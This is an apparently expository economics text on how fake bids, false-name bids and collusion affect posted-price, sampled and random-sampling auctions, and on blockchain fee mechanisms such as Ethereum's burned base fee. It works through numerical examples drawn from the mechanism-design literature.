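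Zeng suggests that resistance to fake bids may help explain why posted prices are so common, and notes that posted prices have become the main way of selling on eBay. But they are also quicker and simpler, so their popularity does not show that fear of fake bids matters much.

A seller who knows little about demand can lose far more. Goldberg and Hartline consider many buyers who all have the same value, somewhere between $1 and $100, with a 1/v chance that it is at least v. As with the similar distribution in the previous section, any posted price in that range earns the same on average, here $1 per buyer. A seller who knew the value would charge that and earn an average of 1 + ln 100, or about $5.61, per buyer. So for at least one possible value, a price chosen in advance, even one picked at random, must earn less than a fifth of what the best single price would.

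Goldberg and Hartline let the price depend on a rough summary of the bids that a small group of bidders can rarely change. One such summary is the number of eligible bids, rounded down to the nearest number in the series u, 2u, 4u and so on, where u is a random number between 1 and 2 whose logarithm is uniform. Adding ten fake bids to 1,000 real ones then changes the rounded count only 1.4% of the time. But when the count changes, it doubles, so it still rises by 1% on average. If the price rose with the count, a seller who cares only about average revenue could therefore still gain from fake bids.

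### When there are not enough units

Now suppose there are k units and n real eligible bids, with n at least k. The seller draws k winners at random, and each pays r, so honest revenue is rk.

If the seller adds f eligible fake bids, each of the n + f bids wins with probability k/(n + f). The number of real winners averages nk/(n + f), so the seller's expected loss is

rk − rnk/(n + f) = rkf/(n + f)

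With r = $10, k = 4 and n = 6, two fake bids cut expected revenue from $40 to $30.

| Fake bids | Average number of real winners | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | $40.00 |
| 1 | 3.43 | $34.29 |
| 2 | 3.00 | $30.00 |
| 6 | 2.00 | $20.00 |

A fee on each sale would not change this loss, because the platform would charge for four sales either way.

If n + f is at most k, every bid wins, so the seller loses only any fees on the fake bids. If there are fewer real bids than units but the fake bids push the total above k, the seller's expected loss is rn(n + f − k)/(n + f). For example, with four units priced at $10 each and three real bids, two fake bids reduce expected revenue from $30 to $24. Fake bids never raise revenue, however many real bids there are, so even a seller who has seen every bid has no reason to add them.

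The seller still has the units that the fake bids won, on average kf/(n + f) of them. If each can later sell for w, the loss shrinks to (r − w)kf/(n + f). In the example, the fake bids win one unit on average, so reselling it for $6 would reduce the loss from $10 to $4. The seller might get the full $10 for it, since on average three of the six real buyers got no unit. The seller would then lose only time and perhaps a second fee. If w is above r, fake bids make a profit by holding back stock, but the seller could do the same openly by offering fewer units or raising the price.

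All this assumes that r depends on no bid, past or present. A seller who uses today's bids to set tomorrow's price is not really posting a price. Suppose a marketplace sets the seller's price and permanently raises it from $10 to $11 after any day when eligible bids exceed the stock. Each day, four units go on sale and four new buyers arrive, all willing to pay $11. If the seller adds one fake bid, real buyers get an average of 3.2 units that day, and the seller loses an average of $8. From the next day on, the seller earns $4 more a day, so the fake bid pays for itself in two days. With unlimited copies and a similar rule that raised the price after a busy day, the fake bid would cost nothing even on the first day. The same problem arises within a single sale if a sample of the bids sets the price, because some of the sampled bids may be fake.

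### A buyer who enters the draw twice

A buyer might also enter the draw under several names. Suppose the buyer values a unit at v = $25 in the example with a price of $10, four units and n = 6 eligible bids, including the buyer's real bid. An honest buyer wins with probability 4/6, and a win is worth $15, so the expected gain is $10.

Sometimes only the real bid is any use to the buyer, perhaps because each ticket carries the name of the person who bid for it. An extra bid then has two costs: it makes the real bid less likely to win, and the buyer must pay for it if it wins. With one extra bid, there are seven bids in the draw and each wins with probability 4/7. The real bid brings in an average of 4/7 × $15 = $8.57, and the fake one costs an average of 4/7 × $10 = $5.71. The expected gain falls from $10 to $2.86. With f extra bids and more bids than units, it is

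(v − r − fr) × k/(n + f)

This always falls as f rises. Even a buyer who could avoid paying for the fake bids would be worse off than with one bid, because the real bid would win less often. If there were enough units for everyone, the buyer would pay for extra units they could not use.

In other sales, a win under any name is just as good, as when someone wants a pair of limited-edition shoes. Suppose the buyer wants only one unit but must pay for every win. One extra name then has the following effects:

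1. The buyer's average number of wins rises from k/n to 2k/(n + 1), an increase of k(n − 1)/(n(n + 1)).
2. Both bids win with probability k(k − 1)/(n(n + 1)), and the second unit is then useless. Subtracting this from the increase in wins, the chance of getting at least one unit rises by k(n − k)/(n(n + 1)).
3. The extra name pays if v times the increase in that chance is more than r times the increase in wins. This simplifies to

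v/r > (n − 1)/(n − k)

In the example the threshold is 5/2, so a buyer who values the unit at $25 neither gains nor loses from one extra name, while a buyer who values it at $40 gains. The table shows the expected gain in each case.

| Extra names | Only the real bid is useful, v = $25 | Any win is useful, v = $25 | Any win is useful, v = $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 1 | $2.86 | $10.00 | $22.86 |
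| 2 | −$2.50 | $8.21 | $22.14 |

The threshold depends heavily on how scarce the units are. If n = k, every bid already wins, so an extra name never helps. If k = 1, nobody can win twice, so the threshold is 1 and anyone willing to pay more than the price gains by adding a name. With 100 eligible bids for four units, the threshold is about 1.03, so a second name is worthwhile for anyone who values the unit at $10.32 or more.

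The threshold falls if the buyer can sell a spare unit for w. Adding a name then raises the buyer's expected gain if v(n − k) + w(k − 1) exceeds r(n − 1). If spare units resell for $6, any buyer in the example with a value above $16 should add a name. A buyer who could decline a second win without paying should always add a name when units are scarce. In that case, the $25 buyer's expected gain would rise from $10 to $12.86.

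If every buyer enters extra names, they all end up worse off. When six buyers each value a unit at $40 and each enters two names, each expects to gain $16.36 instead of $20, because some units go to buyers who already have one. The seller earns $40 either way.

### Who controls the draw

The seller must also have no control over the draw. A seller who controls it can leave out their own fake bids, so those bids no longer lose any sales. Such a seller can also secretly sell places. The buyer with a value of $25 would gain $15 from a guaranteed unit, compared with $10 from an honest draw, so they would pay up to $5 for the guarantee. The seller would collect this in addition to the usual $40.

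This is a practical problem on blockchains, where the miner who puts together a block also chooses its transactions. Shi, Chung and Wu (2022), in *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?*, study a draw that no single miner controls. Users send their bids to a group of miners, who run a multi-party computation, a cryptographic procedure that lets them compute a result together without showing each other their inputs. If most of the miners follow the procedure, the others cannot change or prevent the result.

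The rule itself is the one above. Every bid of at least r is a candidate, the procedure picks k candidates at random, and each winner pays r. The payments are burned, partly because a miner who kept them could secretly refund a friend. Shi and colleagues prove that this rule is safe against three kinds of cheating:

- A buyer does best to enter one truthful bid. An extra eligible bid makes the real one less likely to win and may itself have to pay.
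- Miners earn nothing whatever they do, so they have no reason to enter fake bids.
- Miners who team up with one buyer can gain only what that buyer gains, and that buyer already does best by bidding truthfully.

The result holds even if the miners see all the bids before they act, so the protection comes from the enforced draw, not from secrecy. The part about buyers assumes that they value winning only with their real bid. If winning under any name is just as good to them, the threshold (n − 1)/(n − k) applies here too.

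Two buyers can still gain by colluding under this rule. Suppose there are four units and five eligible bids at a price of $10. One buyer values a unit at $25 and another at exactly $10. The second buyer gains nothing by winning, so they lose nothing by dropping out, which raises the first buyer's chance of winning from 4/5 to 1. The first buyer's expected gain rises by $3, which the two can split.

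This is consistent with Goldberg and Hartline's finding that posted prices withstand collusion. Their definition requires that other people's bids affect neither a buyer's price nor the buyer's chance of getting a unit. A draw among eligible bids meets the first condition but not the second, because each buyer's chance depends on how many others are eligible.

Shi and colleagues prove that no rule can fix this completely. If a rule is truthful, gives miners no reason to cheat, and withstands miners who team up with two buyers, nobody can ever gain anything from it. The proof builds on the argument for posted prices:

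1. A buyer's average gain cannot depend on what another buyer bids, or the two would coordinate.
2. For similar reasons, it cannot depend on whether the other buyer bids at all, and so it cannot depend on the number of bidders.
3. In a very large crowd competing for k units, some buyer has almost no chance of winning, and so an average gain close to zero. Since the size of the crowd cannot matter, the average gain must also be zero when there are few bidders.

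### Diluting the draw

Shi and colleagues therefore settle for a rule, the diluted posted-price auction, under which cheating can gain only a small amount. The auction itself adds bids of zero if they are needed to bring the pool of eligible bids up to a set size T, then draws k bids from the pool. A unit that goes to a zero bid stays unsold. Real winners pay r, and the miners receive a small fixed amount for each.

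When the pool is below T, an eligible buyer who drops out is simply replaced by a zero bid, so nobody else's chance changes. When there are more than T eligible bids, dropping out helps the others only slightly. To keep the total gain of miners and up to c buyers at or below ε, Shi and colleagues set

T = 2c√(kM/ε)

or k if that is larger, where M is the highest possible value. The miners' payment for each real winner is ε/(2c), and r must be at least this much.

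The zero bids prevent as many sales as a seller's fake bids would. Suppose there are four units, values go up to $100, and the aim is to stop two buyers and the miners from gaining more than $1, which makes T 80. With six eligible bids, the rule adds 74 zero bids, which cuts each real buyer's chance of winning from 67% to 5%. At a price of $10, real buyers then pay an average total of $3 instead of $40. With 80 or more eligible bids, the rule adds none and all four units sell, so dilution suits sales in which demand far exceeds supply.

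Dilution also makes false names more tempting to a buyer who can use a win under any name. While the pool is below T, the buyer's extra bid replaces a zero bid, so it does not reduce the real bid's chance of winning. The calculation above then gives a threshold of (T − 1)/(T − k) instead of (n − 1)/(n − k). With six eligible bids, four units and a pool of 80, a second name is profitable for anyone who values a unit at more than $10.39, compared with $25 in the undiluted draw.

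## Auctions that draw a fixed number of bids at random

A fixed-size-sample auction draws m of the submitted bids at random, each with the same chance regardless of its amount, and runs a second-price auction among them. If there are m bids or fewer, all of them enter. Unlike a random draw at a posted price, this auction uses chance only to choose which bids compete, and the sampled bids determine the winner and the price.

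A buyer with a single bid can do no better than bid their value, v, because the amount does not affect the bid's chance of being drawn. A seller's fake bid is less useful than in an ordinary second-price auction because, if drawn, it takes one of a fixed number of places from a real buyer.

### What a blind fake bid costs

Suppose three buyers have values uniform on 0 to 1 and the auction draws m = 2 bids. Without fake bids, the price is the lower of the two drawn values, which averages 1/3. If the seller enters a blind fake bid of 1/2, there are four bids, and the draw includes the fake bid half the time.

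- If the draw leaves out the fake bid, expected revenue is still 1/3.
- If the draw picks it, one real buyer faces a price of 1/2 and accepts half the time, so expected revenue is 1/4.

With one fake bid of 1/2, the sampled auction's expected revenue is 7/24, or about 0.292. It falls to 0.250 with two such bids and 0.217 with three. In an ordinary second-price auction with all three buyers, one fake bid of 1/2 raises expected revenue from 1/2 to 17/32, because it acts as a reserve price and doesn't displace any real bids.

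With n real buyers, where n is at least m, the draw picks a single fake bid with probability m/(n + 1). The seller then has m − 1 real buyers and an effective reserve of 1/2 instead of m real buyers and no reserve. For uniform values, the overall loss works out as

(2/(m + 1) − 1/2ᵐ⁻¹)/(n + 1)

The table shows the effect with ten real buyers.

| Bids drawn | Expected revenue without fake bids | Change from one fake bid of 1/2 |
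|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | −0.015 |
| 5 | 0.667 | −0.025 |
| 10 | 0.818 | −0.016 |
| All, however many | 0.818 | +0.0001 |

Drawing bids at random loses the seller a lot of revenue when m is small, because it discards competition. Compared with an ordinary second-price auction, the seller loses more than half the revenue with ten buyers and m = 2, and about 8% with 100 buyers and m = 20. A seller who knows the monopoly price would do better to announce it as the reserve in an ordinary auction, where blind fake bids are also unprofitable. The advantage of the draw is that, under the conditions below, it deters a blind seller from submitting fake bids whatever the reserve is.

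### Why a real buyer is worth more than a reserve

The loss does not depend on the uniform distribution or on the choice of 1/2. Bulow and Klemperer (1996) proved in *Auctions Versus Negotiations* that a company's owners earn more on average from an auction without a reserve than from the most skilful negotiation with one fewer buyer. The proof assumes that the buyers' values are independent draws from one regular distribution and that no buyer values the company at less than its owners do.

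In their simplest example, values are uniform on 0 to 1, so one buyer facing the best reserve, 1/2, brings in 1/4 on average, and two buyers without a reserve bring in 1/3. The reserve does better when the first buyer's value is above 1/2, bringing in 1/2 compared with an average of 11/24 from adding the second buyer. When the first buyer's value is below 1/2, the reserve brings in nothing, while adding the second buyer brings in 5/24 on average.

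Brown University's *The Bulow-Klemperer Theorem* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof:

1. Run the best possible auction for N buyers. If the item does not sell, give it to one additional buyer for free. This procedure earns the same as the best auction for N buyers, and it always hands over the item.
2. Expected revenue equals the winner's average virtual value φ, and with a regular distribution the buyer with the highest value also has the highest φ. Among auctions that always hand over the item, none therefore earns more than the second-price auction.
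3. The second-price auction with N + 1 buyers therefore earns at least as much as the best auction with N.

In a sampled auction, a fake bid that is drawn takes a real buyer's place and acts as a reserve. By this theorem, the reserve is worth no more to the seller than the buyer it replaces. If the draw picks several fake bids, the seller loses several real buyers but still gets only one reserve, since only the highest fake bid can act as one. Blind fake bids therefore don't raise expected revenue, however many the seller submits, if there are at least m real bids and the values are independent draws from one regular distribution.

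The result extends to k identical units. Bulow and Klemperer's theorem requires k additional buyers to match the best reserve in this case, but one fake bid is still worth no more than the one buyer it replaces, because it can hold back only one unit. If the seller gave that unit for free to the buyer who lost a place, all k units would always be allocated, and by the argument in step 2, no such arrangement earns more than an honest auction with m real buyers.

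### When the conditions fail

If there are fewer real bids than places, a fake bid fills an empty place and pushes nobody out. With two uniform buyers and m = 3, a fake bid of 1/2 raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, as in an ordinary second-price auction. A second fake bid of 1/2 brings it back to 1/3, because there are then four bids for three places and the draw leaves out a real buyer half the time.

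Suppose m = 3 and the seller does not know whether two or three uniform buyers will come. A fake bid of 1/2 raises expected revenue by 1/12 if two come and lowers it by 1/16 if three come, so it is profitable if the probability that only two come is above 3/7. Cancelling the sale when fewer than m bids arrive would not prevent this, because the seller would invent bids to reach m. Announcing a reserve at the monopoly price would remove the incentive to submit fake bids.

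The argument also assumes that an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller. Suppose instead that the seller values it at w and announces w as the reserve. With uniform values and m = 2, the seller's average gain over w is (1 − w)³/3 with two real buyers and (1 − w)²/4 with one real buyer and the best fake bid, so the fake bid pays if w is above 1/4. This agrees with Bulow and Klemperer's calculation that, in their example, an extra buyer must have at least a 75% chance of being serious to be worth as much as the best reserve. Here too, announcing the best reserve, (1 + w)/2, makes fake bids unprofitable.

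When the distribution of buyers' values isn't regular, a fake bid can raise more revenue than the buyer it replaces. In the earlier example, each buyer values the item at $4 (with probability 3/5) or $9. An auction that samples four of these buyers earns $6.62 on average. If a fake bid just under $9 replaces one of them, the seller loses the sale only when all three real buyers have the low value, which happens 22% of the time, and otherwise earns about $9. Average revenue rises to about $7.06. But in a sample of two, the same fake bid cuts average revenue from $4.80 to $3.60.

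### Sellers who see the bids or control the draw

Suppose m = 2 and the real bids are 1, 0.1 and 0.1. Every pair of these bids gives a price of 0.1. A seller who has seen them adds a fake bid of 0.99, which makes six equally likely pairs:

- The bids of 1 and 0.99 meet in one pair, and the real buyer pays 0.99.
- Two real bids meet in three pairs, and the winner pays 0.1.
- The fake bid meets a bid of 0.1 in two pairs and wins, so the seller earns nothing.

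The first fake bid raises average revenue from 0.1 to 1.29/6, or 0.215. A second fake bid of 0.99 raises it to 0.228, but a third lowers it to 0.218 because the draw more often picks two fake bids. A blind seller could place the same fake bids knowing only that one buyer values the item at 1 and the others at 0.1. Bulow and Klemperer's theorem does not apply because these values are not drawn from one distribution.

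More generally, suppose there are three real bids a > b > c and the auction draws two of the bids entered (m = 2). One fake bid just under a raises average revenue if a > b + 2c, and one just under b raises it if b > 2c. With uniform values, at least one of these conditions holds with probability 7/12. A seller who sees the bids and enters the best single fake bid, or none, raises expected revenue from 0.333 to 0.363. In an ordinary second-price auction with the same buyers, the seller could raise it from 0.5 to 0.75, so the draw removes most of the gain from seeing the bids.

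A seller who sees the bids and controls the draw can pick the highest real bid and a fake one just below it, and so earn 0.75 on average. Under the theorem's conditions, a seller who controls the draw but cannot see the bids gains nothing from that control, because no sample that includes a fake bid earns more on average than a sample of m real ones.

### A buyer who enters the sample twice

In an ordinary second-price auction for one item, a buyer's second bid cannot help, because it can only raise the price. In a sampled auction, a second bid also gives the buyer another chance of being drawn. Suppose the auction draws m = 2 bids from n real buyers, one of whom values the item at 1 while the rest bid 0.4. Suppose also that this buyer can bid under two names and benefits equally from winning under either.

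With one bid, the buyer's bid is drawn with probability 2/n, and the buyer then gains 0.6. If the buyer adds a second bid of 1, there are n(n + 1)/2 possible pairs. In 2(n − 1) of them, one bid is the buyer's and the other is a rival's, and the buyer gains 0.6. In one pair, both bids are the buyer's, and the buyer pays 1 and gains nothing. The second bid multiplies the expected gain by 2(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is below 1 for two buyers, exactly 1 for three and above 1 for four or more.

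| Real buyers | Gain with one bid | Gain with a second bid of 1 | Gain with a second bid just above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | just under 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.360 | 0.420 |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.196 | 0.207 |

The last column applies to a buyer who knows what the rivals will bid. This buyer's second, lower bid still beats the rivals but does the buyer little harm when both bids are drawn. Sampling therefore protects against a blind seller but gives buyers a reason to use false names when many people compete for few places in the draw.

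### Using half the bids to price the other half

A seller who has unlimited copies of an item and doesn't know what buyers will pay can also use a random sample of bids to choose a price. Without sampling, the seller could offer each buyer the single price that would earn the most from everyone else's bids. This rule is truthful, because a buyer's own bid does not affect their price, but it can raise very little revenue.

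Goldberg and colleagues describe an auction with 100 buyers, ten of whom bid $10 and the rest $1. Each buyer is offered the price that would earn the most from the other 99. For a $10 bidder, the others are nine $10 bidders and 90 $1 bidders. A price of $1 would earn $99 from them and a price of $10 would earn $90, so the $10 bidder pays $1. For a $1 bidder, a price of $10 would earn the most from the others, so that bidder buys nothing. The auction earns $10, although a single price of $10 would have earned $100. Two fake bids of $10 would raise the price for the $10 bidders to $10 and increase revenue to $100.

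Goldberg and colleagues prove that every rule without a random element that treats buyers alike has inputs on which it does very badly. Their random-sampling optimal pricing works in three steps:

1. Flip a fair coin for each bid to put it in half A or half B.
2. Find the single price that would earn the most from each half.
3. Offer half A's best price to the buyers in half B, and half B's best price to the buyers in half A.

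Suppose half A contains bids of $10, $4 and $1, and half B contains $8, $5 and $2. Half A's best price is $10, which nobody in half B will pay. Half B's best price is $5, which would sell two copies in half B, but only the $10 bidder in half A accepts it, so the auction earns $5.

### A seller's fake bids in the two halves

Suppose the seller enters three fake bids of $8 and all three land in half A. Half A's best price falls to $8, so the $8 bidder in half B now buys at that price. The $10 bidder in half A still pays $5, and revenue from real buyers rises to $13. The fake bids also win at $5 each, but the seller pays that money to itself.

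Placing the fake bids at random does not protect the buyers. In six of the eight equally likely placements of the three fake bids, at least one lands in each half, and the best price in both halves is $8. The $10 and $8 bidders then pay $8 each, for $16 in total. Averaged over all eight placements, revenue is $14.63, more than if all three fake bids had landed in half A. The coin flips only prevent the seller from choosing which half each fake bid lands in, which would let the seller charge $10 to half A and $5 to half B, and earn $20.

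Without fake bids, revenue averages $8.16 over every possible split of these six real bids, with ties going to the lower price. With enough fake bids of $8, revenue is close to $16 for any split.

Lavi, Sattath and Zohar (2017), in *Redesigning Bitcoin's fee market*, describe this as a general strategy. The seller finds the best single price for all the real bids together and enters many fake bids at that price, which makes it the best price in both halves. They conjectured that the strategy never lowers revenue if winning fake bids cost nothing. Yao (2020), in *An Incentive Analysis of Some Bitcoin Fee Designs*, proved the inequality behind this: for any set of bids, random-sampling pricing never earns more than the best single price. To see why, let p(A) and p(B) be the best prices for the two halves.

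1. The buyers in half B face p(A). Since p(B) is the best price for half B, offering them p(B) would earn at least as much.
2. The buyers in half A already face p(B).
3. The auction therefore earns no more than a single price of p(B) offered to everyone, which earns no more than the best single price.

The same inequality limits what the operator can gain by secretly discarding real bids, a tactic Lavi and colleagues also considered. Random-sampling pricing on the remaining bids cannot earn more than the best single price would earn from them, and removing bids never raises that amount.

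The seller's possible gain shrinks as more buyers take part. Goldberg and colleagues prove that if all bids lie in a fixed range, honest revenue approaches that of the best single price as the number of bids grows. In simulations by Lavi and colleagues, this happened reasonably fast for every distribution they tried except the one in which the chance of a value above x is 1/x. Yao proves that for this distribution honest revenue per buyer approaches 1, while revenue per buyer from the best single price grows without limit.

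A seller can profit from fake bids without seeing the real ones. With two buyers whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, random-sampling pricing without fake bids earns 1/6 on average, because half the time both buyers land in the same group and face a price of zero. Adding many fake bids of 1/2 raises this to 1/2. But the fake bids only set a posted price of 1/2, which a seller who knew the distribution could have announced openly. Seeing the bids is worth more to a seller who does not know the distribution, which is the kind of seller this auction is meant for.

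If a platform charges for sales, the seller pays fees on fake bids that win. In the six-bid example, ten fake bids of $8 would cost the seller $8 in fees at a 10% commission, about as much as they add to revenue on average. Goldberg and colleagues adapt the auction to a limited supply of k units by considering only the k highest bids, so a high fake bid can push out a real buyer and lose the seller a sale.

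The coin flips also need protection from manipulation. Lavi and colleagues suggest deriving them from the hash of the finished Bitcoin block, a digital fingerprint that anyone can recompute. A miner who disliked the split would have to repeat the heavy computation needed to make the block.

### A buyer's fake bids in the two halves

Buyers can also try to lower the price they pay by entering fake bids. In the split above, the $10 bidder pays $5, the best price for half B. If that buyer enters eight more bids of $1 and all of them land in half B, the best price there falls to $1, because selling eleven copies at $1 earns $11, while a price of $5 earns only $10. The buyer then pays $1. The extra bids cost nothing because the price offered to half B is $10, so they lose.

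Random assignment makes this much harder. With ties again going to the lower price, the plan works only if at least seven of the eight extra bids land in half B, which happens 3.5% of the time. If the eighth lands in half A, it also wins and costs $1. The plan can also backfire. If seven extra bids land in half A, they lower that half's best price to $1, and the one in half B then wins and costs $1. The average gain is only 8 cents.

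Adding more bids makes both the lower price and a win by the extra bids more likely. With 20 extra bids, each half receives at least seven of them 88% of the time. Both prices are then $1, so all the extra bids win and the buyer pays $21 instead of $5. The average loss is about $14.60.

A buyer may still gain by choosing the extra bid more carefully. Lavi and colleagues wrote that they did not know how to construct an example in which extra bids help a buyer who cannot control the split, but a small one exists. Suppose a buyer bids $10 and two rivals bid $2 each. With one bid, the buyer pays nothing a quarter of the time, when both rivals land in the buyer's own half, and $2 otherwise, for an average of $1.50.

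Now the buyer adds a second bid of $1.01. If it lands in the buyer's own half, nothing changes. If it lands in the other half, there are three possibilities:

- With no rivals there, the price is $1.01 instead of zero.
- With one rival there, two sales at $1.01 earn more than one at $2, so the price falls from $2 to $1.01.
- With both rivals there, two sales at $2 earn more than three at $1.01, so the price stays at $2.

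The middle case is twice as likely as either of the others, so the average price when the extra bid lands in the other half is $1.26. Overall, the buyer's average price falls from $1.50 to $1.38. The extra bid never costs the buyer anything, because it either loses or wins at a price of zero. Random-sampling pricing is therefore truthful only if each buyer has one bid, which is hard to enforce where buyers can create new identities for free.

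### Reserve prices learned from past bids

A seller who holds many auctions can use earlier bids as the sample. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, by Deng, Lavi and colleagues, studies the most common method. The seller ranks N past bids from highest to lowest, multiplies each bid by its rank, and uses the bid with the largest product as the reserve in later auctions. This price would have earned the most from those past bids.

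Fake bids in the records can move this reserve in either direction. Suppose the real bids are uniform on 0 to 1, there are a great many of them, and fake bids make up a share a of the total. If the fake bids are all 1, the share of recorded bids at or above a price p is 1 − (1 − a)p, and the learned reserve is 1/(2(1 − a)). Somebody who wants a low reserve would instead put all the fake bids at the lowest price q that they can make look best:

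q = (1 − √(1 − (1 − a)²))/(2(1 − a))

The table shows the learned reserve and what it earns from a single real buyer.

| Share of fake bids | Reserve if fakes are 1 | Expected revenue | Reserve if fakes are q | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1% | 0.505 | 0.250 | 0.434 | 0.246 |
| 10% | 0.556 | 0.247 | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| 30% | 0.714 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.162 |

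Neither kind of fake bid helps a seller who chooses the reserve, since the honest method already finds the monopoly price. A seller who once placed shill bids and forgot to remove them from the records would set the reserve too high. Buyers gain from a lower reserve, and they can place low bids under false names for free because those bids lose. When a small share a of the records is fake, such bids lower the reserve by a fraction of about √(2a). Faking 1% of the records lowers it by 13%.

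Deng and colleagues study how much a buyer gains by bidding lower to reduce a future reserve price. In their model, the seller collects bids in second-price auctions without a reserve, then uses them to set the reserve for a second series. They prove that if one buyer controls f of the N bids, the average proportional fall in the reserve is at most of order f(log N)³/√N for distributions with a monotone hazard rate. For values in a fixed range, the bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to (log N)²/N^(1/3) for a given f. Bidding truthfully is therefore close to the best choice when each buyer supplies few of the bids. This conclusion does not cover a buyer who can submit any number of bids under false names.

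*Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (2019) looks for ways for buyers to shade their bids so that the seller has a reason to lower the reserve, even when the seller has only a limited sample to learn from.

A single extreme bid can do more damage than many moderate ones. With 99 real bids between 0 and 1, the best price earns the seller about 25 in total. One fake bid of 30 would make 30 look like the best price, and the seller would sell nothing. The method Deng and colleagues analyze guards against this by ignoring prices that only a small fraction of past bidders would have paid.

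*Robust Learning of Optimal Auctions* (Guo, Jordan and Zampetakis, 2021) considers bid records that somebody may have corrupted in any way, as long as the recorded share of bids below each price is within α of the true share. Its method finds the lowest regular distribution consistent with the records and runs the best auction for that distribution. Choosing the lowest is safe because an auction designed for weaker demand earns at least as much when real demand is stronger.

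The method loses a share of the best possible revenue roughly proportional to α if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, and to √α if it is only regular. Guo and colleagues prove that no method can do better, except by constant and logarithmic factors. If 1% of the records are fake, the unavoidable loss is on the order of 1% in the first case and 10% in the second. But the seller has to estimate what share of the bids are fake.

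Shill bids are hard to spot in ordinary bidding data. According to *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), 77.4% of the 190,140 bidders in 65,788 online car auctions never won, and the runner-up's last bid averaged 97.5% of the winning bid. A shill account that always loses and bids just below the winner would fit these patterns. Even the genuine bids in such records may differ from what bidders would pay, because some bidders wait too long or raise the price in large jumps.

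### Fake bids that mislead buyers who learn

A seller can also use shill bids to mislead buyers who learn from past auctions, without losing a sale. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (Foscari, Tullii and Perchet, 2026) studies a buyer who is learning how much to bid over T first-price auctions. Only the real competing bid determines whether the buyer wins. After a loss, the buyer sees only the higher of that bid and a shill bid, so the competition can seem stronger than it was.

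Foscari and colleagues measure the buyer's total shortfall compared with always using the best fixed bid. With honest reports, this shortfall grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of auctions. If the buyer ignores the distorted reports and learns only from winning and losing, it grows as T^(2/3). Over a million auctions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfalls would be 1,000 and 10,000.

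A buyer who knows the distribution of the shill bids can correct for them and sometimes recover the faster rate. Foscari and colleagues prove that, in one class of cases, no method can do substantially better than theirs.

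## Block-space auctions, where a winning fake bid costs money

Each block on a blockchain can hold a limited number of transactions, so users bid for space, and the miner who assembles the block sells it. Miners see the bids first, then choose which ones go into the block, and can add transactions of their own. The blockchain's software then calculates who pays what from the finished block, which is the only step miners don't control.

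Suppose a block has three places and the bids are $10, $8, $7 and $2. Under the second-price rule, each winner pays the highest losing bid, $2, so the miner earns $6. If the miner adds a fake bid of $6.90, the price rises to $6.90 and revenue to $20.70. The fake bid costs the miner nothing because it loses.

Roughgarden (2020), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, notes that the software can use only the bids recorded in the block, so a losing bid cannot set the price unless it takes up room. One workable alternative is to charge every winner the lowest winning bid, but a miner can still profit from fake bids. In Roughgarden's example, the three highest bids are 10, 8 and 3, and an honest miner earns 3 × 3 = 9. A miner who replaces the bid of 3 with a fake bid of 8 earns 2 × 8 = 16. The fake bid wins, but the miner pays the price to themselves and loses only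 the sale to the lowest bidder.

A first-price auction removes the incentive to submit fake bids. Bitcoin uses one, and Ethereum did when Roughgarden was writing. But users have to guess what others will bid. Suppose a user values the only place in a block at 10 and everyone else bids three quarters of their value. The user's best bid is 7.51 if the highest rival value is 10, and 6.01 if it is 8.

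### Three requirements

Chung and Shi (2021), in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, ask whether any rule for selling places can meet three requirements at once:

- **Truthful users.** The auction is truthful, and a user gains nothing by adding fake bids.
- **An honest miner.** The miner gains nothing by adding fake bids or leaving out real ones, even after seeing every bid.
- **No profitable side deals.** The miner and a group of up to c users cannot raise their combined gain by breaking the rules together.

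The third requirement matters because a real bid can raise the price just as a fake one can. In the first example, the miner could pay the $2 bidder to bid $6.90. That bidder would still lose, and the two could share the extra $14.70. Chung and Shi worry more about deals between miners and users than about deals among users, because users come and go, while everyone knows who the big miners are, and a program on the blockchain can enforce the agreement.

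### Burning the price

Ethereum's answer was a posted price for each block, called the base fee, which depends only on earlier blocks. Every transaction in the block must pay it, and Ethereum burns the money. Users can add a tip, which goes to the miner.

Under this rule, a fake bid has no effect if it stays out of the block, because no bid in the current block can change the base fee. If it gets in, the miner pays the whole base fee plus the cost of processing it. Ethereum measures computation in units called gas, and a simple transfer uses 21,000 of them. In Roughgarden's illustration, the price is 100 gwei per unit (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency) and an ether is worth $600, so the fee for the transfer is $1.26.

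If the miner received the base fee instead, a fake transaction would cost only the processing. But Roughgarden says the main reason for burning the fee is to prevent side deals. Suppose the base fee is $10 and a user values a place in the block at $6. If the miner receives the $10, the user can pay it and take a secret refund of $5, leaving the user $1 and the miner $5 better off. If Ethereum burns the $10, buying the place would leave the pair $4 worse off in total.

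The base fee rises when blocks are more than half full and falls when they are less than half full:

new fee = old fee × (1 + (1/8) × (gas used − target)/target)

The target is half the maximum block size. A full block raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. With the figures above and a target of 12.5 million gas, a miner who filled the other half of a block with fake transactions would burn $750. The next base fee would rise by 12.5%, which would earn the miner nothing.

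Over many blocks, miners would prefer a lower base fee, since whatever Ethereum does not burn can go to them as tips. Roughgarden considers a single miner who controls every block. This miner would publish empty blocks until the base fee was close to zero, then sell places at the monopoly price and keep the money. Thirty-five empty blocks, which would have taken under eight minutes at the time, would cut the base fee by 99%. Roughgarden argues that the obstacles to miners colluding in this way are about as strong as under a first-price auction.

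In a first-price auction, a cartel of miners could use fake transactions to hide that it was restricting supply. In one of Roughgarden's examples, a full block of 12.5 million gas would sell at 50 gwei per unit, but a cartel would earn more by selling only 10 million at about 67 gwei. A long run of blocks that were one fifth empty would reveal the cartel. The miners could make the restriction hard to prove by filling the gap with their own transactions and paying the fees to themselves.

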